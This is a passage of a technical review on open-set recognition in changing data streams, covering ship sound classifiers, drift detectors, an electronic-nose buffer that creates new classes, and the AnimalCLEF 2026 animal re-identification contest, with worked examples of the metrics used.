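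Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *UniqueShip*, avoid this leakage by keeping all clips of a vessel on the same side of the split, and doing the same with background noise recorded on the same day. When they split DeepShip this way instead of at random, accuracy at classifying ship types fell from 71% to 59%. On another dataset, VTUAD, it fell from 89% to 42%. Doubling the number of vessels in training raised accuracy by about 2.5 points, while doubling the hours of sound raised it by about 1.

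### Three kinds of change

Yang and colleagues describe the data at time t as a mixture:

p_t(x) = (1 − π_t) × p_t^known(x) + π_t × p_t^unknown(x)

Here p_t(x) says how likely the input x is at time t, and π_t is the share of inputs that come from unknown classes. The subscripts mean that the share and both parts may change. The known part can in turn be written as a sum over the known classes k:

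p_t^known(x) = Σ q_t(k) × p_t(x | k)

The term q_t(k) is the frequency of class k among known inputs, and p_t(x | k) describes what members of that class look or sound like. The two formulas distinguish three ways a stream can change.

| Change | Part of the formula | Example at sea | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | π_t or p_t^unknown | the first ferry of an unlisted type | reject |
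| New appearance of known classes | p_t(x given k) | a new hydrophone | correct the input or adapt |
| New class frequencies | q_t(k) | more passenger ships in summer | adjust the class probabilities |

The population shift in the celebrity and butterfly experiments is a change of this general kind, but it happens only once, between training and use. In a stream, all three changes can happen at the same time, and repeatedly.

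All three alter p_t(x), so a rise in unusual inputs could come from any of them. MSTA distinguishes new appearance from new classes by tracking the lower quartile of its rejection scores, the value that a quarter of them fall below. Suppose eight recent clips score 1 through 8, and the second-lowest score is taken as the quartile. If clips of an unknown type replace the last two and score 20 each, the quartile stays at 2. If a new hydrophone adds 3 to every score, the quartile rises to 5. The method assumes that most of the recent clips are of known types. It uses 600 clips, or 50 minutes of sound, which can come from as few as ten recordings, so a run of unknown ships could mislead it.

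*On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes changes in the underlying data from correlation between neighbouring inputs. Recording order is an example of correlation. The overall share of tugs can stay the same all day even though each batch contains either only tugs or none.

### When the share of unknown inputs changes

Suppose a detector flags 80% of unknown inputs and 10% of known ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 inputs as the share of unknown inputs changes.

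| Unknown share | Unknown inputs flagged | Known inputs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 700 | 77% |

The detector and its AUROC are the same in every row, but an inspector who checks every flag would find the system almost useless in the first row and quite good in the third. A stricter threshold may work better when unknown inputs are rare. For example, if 1% of inputs are unknown, 45% of flags would be correct with a threshold that flags 40% of unknown inputs and 0.5% of known ones, though it would miss 60% of the unknown inputs.

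An operator can estimate the share of unknown ships from the total number of flags if the two rates hold. At a 10% share, the detector flags 0.8 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 17% of inputs, so an operator who sees 17% could infer a 10% share. But rough seas might raise the false flag rate on known ships from 10% to 17%, and the operator would then infer a 10% share when no unknown ship had passed.

When a method learns from the stream, the share of unknown inputs affects the model itself as well as the meaning of its flags. Yang and colleagues tested ten methods on distorted ImageNet photographs, first with equal numbers of known and unknown images and then with 70% unknown. The frozen network's AUROC barely changed, from 0.680 to 0.681. Every adaptive method scored lower in the second test on their version of the H-score. COME fell the most, from 63.7 to 53.5, largely because its accuracy on known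 classes dropped from 58% to 13% when it was tested with one of the six sets of unknown images.

The paper's own method, TALOR, does not change the network's weights. It estimates how far the distortion has moved the embeddings, using the parts of each embedding that have little effect on the class scores, and subtracts that estimate from the parts that affect the scores most. This raised the frozen network's H-score from 56.4 to 66.1 when known and unknown inputs were equally common, and by 10.2 points when 70% of inputs were unknown.

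### Testing over time

A test of a changing stream should give the system only the data available at each moment. Training data should come first, then calibration data, then test data, as with the animal photographs that the contest organisers split by date. A random split would let the system train on recordings from a hydrophone introduced a month after the sounds it is being tested on.

The system should also give its final answer for each item before learning from it. MSTA answers for each batch of 16 clips before using it to update the input correction, the threshold and the classifier. TALOR updates its estimate with the current batch before answering for it. This is fair because it uses no labels, but the system must wait until the batch is complete.

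An average over the whole stream can hide a failure. A system that is right 90% of the time for six months and 20% in the seventh averages 80%. Results for each period would show the drop and whether the system recovered. Hu and colleagues' tables give averages over all seven scenes, so they do not show which conditions did the most harm.

Thresholds, and any rules for moving them, need to be fixed before the test begins. Hu and colleagues used one stream to choose the setting that controls the switch between encoders, and kept another entirely out of tuning. MSTA scored 56.8 on the stream it was not tuned on, close to its 57.6 and 57.1 on the others. On vibration recordings of machine bearings, the unchanged MSTA scored 65.7, while an ordinary network without adaptation scored 74.7. A change of speed or load had pushed the scores of known bearings above the threshold's upper limit, so MSTA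 rejected many of them. When Hu and colleagues let the limit rise with the scores, the result improved to 78.6. They made that change after seeing the failure, so the 78.6 is weaker evidence than the 65.7.

The last thing to measure is delay, or how long a change goes unnoticed. *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (Komorniczak, 2026) uses two related distances. D1 is the average distance from each alarm to the nearest real change, and D2 is the average distance from each real change to the nearest alarm.

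| Alarms in periods | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|
| 52, 53 and 55 | 3.3 | 33.5 |
| 54, 90 and 123 | 12.3 | 3.5 |

The first detector raises no false alarms but misses the second change. The second detector finds both changes and raises one false alarm. Both measures count an alarm just before a change as much as one just after it, so neither is quite a delay.

### Nearly 2,000 artificial streams

Komorniczak generated 1,950 streams of tabular data, ten for each of 195 configurations. Each stream has 40,000 rows with 50 numerical features, and the rows arrive in chunks of 200. Two classes are known at the start and others appear later. Because the data are artificial, the exact time of each change is known.

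The method, OWADD, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar inputs better than unfamiliar ones. To detect changes in the data as a whole, OWADD compares rebuilding errors in the current chunk with stored earlier ones. To detect individual inputs from new classes, it checks whether their errors are unusual compared with those from the first chunk. This check uses a second copy of the autoencoder, so that retraining after a change does not make the system treat a new class as normal.

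The configurations work out to 1,800 streams for testing change detection, with up to four shifts in the known classes and three to seven new classes. Among seven detectors, OWADD ranked second on D1, third on D2 and joint first on a measure that compares the number of alarms with the number of changes. CDDD had the best D1 but did badly on D2 because, like the first detector in the table above, it tended to miss new classes. All the detectors were worse at detecting new classes that made up a small part of each chunk.

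The other 150 streams tested whether methods can recognise individual inputs from new classes. The table shows results for nine new classes, both with classes that overlap a lot and with classes that lie far apart. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of known inputs accepted and the share of unknown inputs rejected.

| Method | Overlapping: known accepted | Unknown rejected | Balanced accuracy | Far apart: known accepted | Unknown rejected | Balanced accuracy |
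|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWADD | 83% | 41% | 0.62 | 85% | 95% | 0.90 |
| ECSMiner | 74% | 51% | 0.62 | 66% | 100% | 0.83 |
| MINAS | 98% | 5% | 0.51 | 98% | 87% | 0.93 |
| Classifier confidence | 70% | 47% | 0.58 | 96% | 54% | 0.75 |

OWADD had the best average rank for balanced accuracy, though its lead over ECSMiner was not statistically significant. MINAS was best when classes were well separated but accepted nearly everything when they overlapped. With overlapping classes, its balanced accuracy of 0.51 looks close to the others' results, but the harmonic mean of its two rates is only 0.09.

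The known classes didn't shift in these 150 streams, so the results don't show whether OWADD can recognise new classes while the known ones are also changing, which is the hard part of the ship problem. New classes made up a fixed 20% of the data when they appeared, all the shifts were sudden, and Komorniczak tuned every method on the kinds of stream used in the test.

### A guarantee when known classes shift too

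*Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) examines when it is possible in principle to find a new class while the known classes are changing. The learner has labelled training data and unlabelled data from deployment, which contains the known classes in a changed mix and one new class.

An easier version of the problem, in which class frequencies change and a new class arrives but each known class keeps its appearance, has a solution (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022). The conditions that are enough in that setting no longer suffice when appearance can also change, and Chaudhari and colleagues prove that no method can then do better than chance on some problems. Suppose all the training daisies are white, and the new data contain yellow flowers and blue flowers. One group is daisies in a new colour and the other is a new species,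 but it is impossible to tell which is which from the unlabelled photographs.

Their own guarantee rests on two assumptions:

- **Overlap.** Known classes in use produce only inputs that could also have occurred in training, though perhaps much more or less often. Yellow daisies must therefore have been possible in training.
- **Separability.** Some model available to the learner can separate the new class from the known ones without error.

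Under these assumptions, anything that appears after deployment but could never have occurred in training must belong to the new class. A learner with unlimited data and perfect training can find it.

The choice of method matters when data is limited. A common approach, the domain discriminator, trains a network to tell training data from new data and flags whatever looks new. Suppose the known classes are indoor scenes, shops make up 10% of the training photographs but 60% of the new ones, and the new class is a rare outdoor scene. The discriminator can do well by flagging shops, because a shop photograph probably comes from the new data. Chaudhari and colleagues' method, CoLOR, instead searches for a rule that flags a set share of the new data and almost none of the training data. Flagging shops would flag 10% of the training photographs, so CoLOR needs a different rule, such as one that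 flags the outdoor scenes. The right share isn't known in advance, so CoLOR tries several at once, each with its own output, and keeps the output that flags the most new data while flagging under 1% of held-out training data.

Their theorem gives conditions under which, with high probability, a simplified CoLOR has an AUROC above 0.9 while the discriminator's is below 0.5, worse than guessing. It applies to linear models with more features than examples, one known class, Gaussian noise, and a new class whose signal is much weaker than the shift. The new class must also be very rare, making up less than about 0.2% of the new data if the training and new data are equally large. In the experiments, new classes averaged roughly 7% to 16%.

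Experiments on photographs of scenes give similar results outside the theorem's conditions. The table reports the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages the share of flags that are correct over the detector's possible thresholds. Random guessing scores about 0.07 on this measure, the share of inputs that are unknown, compared with 0.5 on AUROC.

| Method | AUROC, no shift | AUROC, shift | Precision–recall area, no shift | Precision–recall area, shift |
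|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain discriminator | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| ARPL, which uses no new data | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| CoLOR | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Many of the discriminator's flags are wrong under the shift, despite its fairly high AUROC of 0.91. CoLOR's advantage over the next best method was much narrower on the small photographs of CIFAR-100 (AUROC 0.77 against 0.76) and on product reviews (0.79 against 0.76).

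The ship streams probably break the overlap assumption, because a new hydrophone can make known ships sound unlike any training recording. Separability is harder to judge, because MSTA could barely tell unseen ship types from new vessels of known types, but a better model might be able to. CoLOR also needs a sizeable collection of new data before it can train, so it would suit a harbour authority reviewing a month of recordings better than one that must identify each ship as it passes.

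## Creating new classes while the system runs

MSTA can reject an unfamiliar type of ship, but it never adds that type as a new class, however many examples it sees. To create a class, a system has to collect the inputs it rejects and group those that belong together. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (Siwek, Grzywacz and Tran, 2026) tested this on an electronic nose, a set of gas sensors whose combined response identifies a smell.

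Siwek and colleagues infected germinating acorns with five pathogens that rot tree roots and measured the air around the acorns. Each reading is a list of 14 numbers, one per sensor channel. The data contain 330 readings for each pathogen and 330 for a control without a pathogen. The researchers treated each pathogen in turn as the unknown class and repeated this for five divisions of the readings (folds), which gave 25 simulations.

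### A buffer for unfamiliar smells

A neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine first learn to name the known smells. New readings then go through a cycle:

1. Two tests score how unfamiliar the reading is. One measures the Mahalanobis distance from its embedding to the nearest class mean. The other is a small network that learned to spot artificial readings, which lie between known classes or far outside them. About 95% of held-out known readings score below each test's threshold.
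2. If both tests flag the reading, the system puts it in a buffer.
3. When the buffer holds 20 readings, the system declares them a new class.
4. It retrains all three classifiers on the original training data plus the 20 buffered readings.

The distance test alone flagged 87.3% of readings from new pathogens and 5.2% of readings from known ones. Requiring both tests to agree lowered these figures to 66.8% and 0.8%.

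| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Simulations in which the buffer filled | 19 of 25 |
| Median number of readings before it filled | 54 |
| Share of buffered readings that came from the new pathogen | 97.1% |
| Accuracy on old classes before the update | 98.7% |
| Accuracy on old classes after the update | 99.3% |
| Accuracy on the new class | 98.2% |

All rows except the first cover only the 19 simulations in which the buffer filled. If the other six are counted as zero accuracy, average accuracy on the new class is about 75%.

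Siwek and colleagues measured accuracy on the old classes with readings they had already used to set the thresholds and had sent through the stream, so the result is weak evidence that the update did no harm. The rise of 0.6 points amounts to about two readings in 330. All the accuracy figures may also be too high because each class has only 15 jars, with about 22 readings per jar taken 1.2 seconds apart. The data file does not record which reading came from which jar, so the buffer and the test may share jars.

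### Why the buffer sometimes failed to fill

The buffer filled up in all 15 simulations of the first three folds, where the classifiers had classified every known reading correctly. It filled up in three of the five simulations in the fourth fold, where accuracy was 99.9%, and in one of the five in the fifth, where accuracy was 93.6%.

Each stream contained about 264 readings from the new pathogen. If fewer than 20 of these reached the buffer in six of the 25 simulations, the two tests together flagged less than 8% of them in those six. The average over all 25 was 66.8%, so the tests must have flagged roughly 87% in the other 19.

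Siwek and colleagues do not give a cause because they can't link the readings to particular cultures or sessions, but the way they set the thresholds may explain it. Suppose 95% of held-out known readings usually lie within a distance of 10 from their class means. The threshold is then 10, and the system flags a new pathogen at 15. In a fold where the held-out readings differ more from the training readings, the threshold might be 20, and the same pathogen would pass as known. The classifiers would also make more mistakes in such a fold. This could explain the fourth fold too, since readings can move away from their own class mean without crossing into another class.

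Sensor changes after deployment could have the same effect. On a public set of gas measurements collected over 36 months, the distance score's AUROC was 0.628, compared with 0.971 on the acorns. Siwek and colleagues did not test class creation on the gas data.

### Sorting new animals: AnimalCLEF 2026

The electronic nose treats everything in the buffer as one class. This would fail if two new pathogens arrived together, a case the simulations did not test. Wildlife photographs routinely raise this problem because a survey can include dozens of new animals. ImageCLEF's *Discovery and Re-Identification of Individual Animals* explains that biologists have to know which photographs show the same animal before they can add it to a catalogue. The 2026 contest tested this step.

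Teams had to group 2,409 photographs of lynxes, salamanders, sea turtles and Texas horned lizards by individual. There was a gallery for the first three species but none for the lizards. The organisers scored the groups with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which looks at pairs of photographs:

ARI = (S − E) / ((T + P)/2 − E), where E = T × P / N

N is the total number of pairs, T is the number that show the same animal, and P is the number that the system puts in the same group. S is the number that meet both conditions. E is the expected value of S if the system formed groups of the same sizes at random.

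Suppose there are three photographs of lynx A and three of lynx B, so N = 15 and T = 6.

| Groups | P | S | E | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, BBB | 6 | 6 | 2.4 | 1 |
| AA, A, BBB | 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.71 |
| AA, ABBB | 7 | 4 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| AAABBB | 15 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| A, A, A, B, B, B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting off one photograph lowers the score less here than putting it with the wrong animal. The unadjusted Rand index, the share of photograph pairs that the grouping correctly puts together or keeps apart, would be 9/15, or 60%, for the last row. With hundreds of animals, it would be nearly 100% for such a grouping, because almost all pairs show different animals.

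An animal with 100 photographs contributes 4,950 pairs to the index and one with two photographs contributes a single pair, so the animals photographed most often dominate the score. The index also does not depend on names, so giving a whole group the name of the wrong known animal does not lower the score unless another group already has that name and the two merge.

### Grouping first, naming second

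The winning entry, *Calibrated Similarity and Graph Clustering for Open-Set Animal Re-Identification* (ElBassat, Elkerdany and colleagues, 2026), scored pairs of photographs by combining MiewID embeddings with local matching, as the best teams had done in 2025. It compared the query photographs with one another as well as with the gallery.

They then linked similar query photographs and grouped them with an algorithm called Chinese Whispers. Each photograph starts with its own label. The algorithm visits the photographs in random order, gives each one the label with the largest total similarity among its neighbours, and repeats until the labels settle. It doesn't need to be given the number of animals in advance, but because the order is random, two runs can give slightly different groups.

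Finally, the system takes a vote among the photographs in a group to decide whether they show a known animal. It counts a photograph's vote only if the best match passes both the similarity and margin rules used for the statues. For lynxes, one version of the system required a score of 0.49 and a margin of 0.26. The scores below are invented.

| Photograph in the group | Best match | Second-best score | Margin | Vote |
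|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lynx 12, 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | lynx 12 |
| 2 | lynx 12, 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | none |
| 3 | lynx 7, 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | none |

The algorithm labels all three photographs lynx 12. A system that judged them one at a time would have labeled the last two as new animals. If no photograph in a group confidently matches a known animal, the algorithm treats the group as a new animal. However, one confident match can also mislabel a photograph of a different animal that the algorithm put in the same group.

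| Version of the winning system | ARI |
|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 0.212 |
| MiewID for the embeddings | 0.549 |
| Animals cut out of their backgrounds | 0.579 |
| Colours and edges enhanced for each species | 0.576 |
| Chinese Whispers for the grouping | 0.667 |
| Majority vote of three versions | 0.704 |

Another of the team's entries scored 0.711 with a single version by calibrating the similarity scores on the enhanced pictures. These results are not comparable with the winning 2025 score of 0.713, which used a different measure.

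The fifth-placed team, which scored 0.674, describes in *DS@GT ARC at AnimalCLEF 2026* how one false link can merge two animals. If A matches B and B matches C, a method that treats every link as certain puts all three together. If two salamanders have ten photographs each, one wrong link between them can therefore create a merged group with 100 wrong pairs. Chinese Whispers can resist this because it gives each photograph the label with the highest total link weight. A photograph with nine links of 0.8 to its own group and one of 0.9 to the other keeps its label, because the totals are 7.2 and 0.9.

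The team therefore accepted links between salamander photographs very cautiously and divided the 689 photographs into 574 groups, 523 of them with a single photograph. The numbers of lynx, salamander and turtle photographs are identical to those in the 2025 queries. If they are the same photographs, the salamander photographs show only 108 individuals, and counting the groups would overestimate that number more than fivefold. The ARI can still be fairly high because the lynxes, with many photographs each, contribute most of the pairs.

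### Reject, label, learn

The electronic nose is an example of open-world recognition, which Bendale and Boult (2014) define in *Towards Open World Recognition* as a repeating cycle. The system names inputs from known classes and rejects the rest, a labelling process assigns the rejected inputs to classes, and the system learns the new classes without retraining from scratch. They would ideally automate every step, but in their own work people supply the labels.

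Their classifier stores the mean of each class, as the cattle system does, and accepts only inputs within a fixed distance of a class mean. Learning the distance measure took 15 hours for 50 ImageNet classes and 22 hours for 200, but they learned it once and then kept it fixed.

To test it, they reserved 500 ImageNet classes as known and 500 as unknown. In the larger experiment, the classifier began with 200 known classes and gained 100 at a time until it had all 500. After each addition, they tested it on the classes it knew so far, with and without photographs from 100, 200 or 500 unknown classes. The open-world error is the sum of two rates:

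open-world error = share of known inputs named wrongly + share of unknown inputs not rejected

A system that misnames 30% of known inputs and accepts 20% of unknown ones has an error of 0.5. The worst possible error is 2. In the final stage, with 500 known and 500 unknown classes, accuracy was almost 74% higher than that of a similar classifier that never rejects inputs.

The image features are long out of date, but the protocol is still useful because it tests the system on both old and new classes after every addition. However, the new classes arrive as correctly labelled training photographs regardless of what the system rejected earlier, so its mistakes at one stage never affect what it learns at the next. The electronic-nose simulations do include this effect, since the buffer contains the system's own false alarms.

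### What category discovery takes for granted

Category discovery is an attempt to automate the labelling step. *Generalized Category Discovery* (2022) defines the task for a fixed collection of images, some of them labelled. The system has to assign a class to every unlabelled image, whether or not that class appears among the labels. An earlier version of the task assumed that all the unlabelled images came from new classes.

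A ship detector or an electronic nose has no large collection of examples to cluster when the first new input arrives. It must either wait for one to build up or decide with very little evidence. The number of new classes is also unknown. One common method tries different numbers of clusters and keeps the number whose clusters best match the labelled images, but this too needs a large batch. New classes usually start small, which is a problem for methods that assume classes of similar size. *Category Discovery*, a survey by He, Liu and Han (2025), reports that many methods make this assumption, that many favour known classes, and that estimating the number of classes remains difficult.

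Some later methods don't need a batch. One, described by He and colleagues, turns each input into a short binary code and creates a class whenever the code differs too much from all existing ones. For example, if codes in a class may differ by at most one digit and a known class has the code 1011, the input 1010 joins that class and 0100 starts a new one. The method responds immediately, but a single faulty reading can create a class. The electronic nose's buffer of 20 protects against isolated faults but adds a delay.

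### How one mistake leads to others

Inputs falsely accepted as a known class never reach the buffer, so it collects the members of a new class that look least like the known ones. A model that learns from the buffer may keep misclassifying the rest. The problem is worse if the system also learns from its own answers. Siwek and colleagues' system can add a reading to a known class's training data when all three classifiers agree with at least 90% confidence. In tests of this kind of rule, only one of 7,960 accepted readings was misclassified, but every smell in those tests had labelled examples. An unknown smell that passed the rule would become training data for the wrong class.

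Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) write in *Open-world Machine Learning* that if a network maps new classes into the region of known ones, learning the new classes afterwards can make it forget the old ones.

A false rejection instead puts a known input into the buffer. This rarely mattered in the electronic-nose simulations, where about 44% of the stream came from the new pathogen. The table applies the average rates of the two combined tests, 66.8% and 0.8%, to streams with a smaller share of new readings.

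| Share of readings from a new class | Readings needed to fill the buffer | Buffered readings that are really new |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 66 | 99% |
| 10% | 270 | 90% |
| 1% | 1,370 | 46% |
| 0% | 2,500 | 0% |

In the last row, the system creates a class entirely from false alarms after 2,500 readings, or roughly 114 jars. This could happen sooner, because readings from the same jar are similar and a single odd jar might fill the buffer. Periodically removing old readings from the buffer would help against scattered false alarms but would delay the discovery of a rare class.

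If those false alarms come mostly from one known class, the new class duplicates it. Later inputs from the known class may match either version, and the duplicate can keep growing. For lynxes, one animal would have two records, which affects population estimates in the same way as any false "new" answer. Siwek and colleagues suggest that an expert could label the buffered samples, which would catch such cases before the update.

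### Adding to the gallery or retraining

A system with a gallery can enrol the buffered inputs as a new class. Vazgecen, Sestito and colleagues (2026), in *Non-frontal face recognition using GANs and memristor-based classifiers*, did this in a face recognition system for drones. The system knew 11 people and rejected seven pictures of another person. Once the rejected embeddings were numerous and consistent enough, it averaged them into a new gallery entry without retraining the network. The demonstration included only one new person, whose pictures came from a studio dataset rather than the drone, which probably made them easier to separate.

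The same system also gradually moves the entries of known people towards new pictures. It uses an unlabelled picture for this only if the nearest entry and the network's own classifier give the same name, so that fewer misidentified pictures shift an entry.

Adding a gallery entry doesn't change the other embeddings, but it can cause queries from old classes to be misclassified. In the flower gallery from the opening example, a poppy photograph at (0.352, 0.936) scores 0.936 against the stored poppy and is named correctly. After somebody enrols the orchid at (0.6, 0.8), the photograph scores 0.96 against the orchid and is misclassified as one. A new entry also can't restore a difference that the network learned to ignore, as with the skin lesions.

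Retraining can teach the network new features, but the system then needs a new gallery and new thresholds. Training only on the new class also tends to make the network worse at recognizing the others. Siwek and colleagues avoided this by keeping all the original training data, which is easy with a few hundred readings per class but much harder with millions of photographs.

More training does not always help with classes that appear later. ElBassat and colleagues trained two copies of MiewID further on the known animals. Alone, the copies scored 0.637 and 0.657, below the original's 0.667, but combining all three models gave the winning result.

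Checking whether a system retains its old classes requires testing it before and after each update, on readings that were not used to set thresholds or fill the buffer. The check must also cover more than one update, because a loss too small to notice after the first could add up over the next ten. Each electronic-nose simulation created at most one class, so the simulations could not show whether losses accumulate this way.
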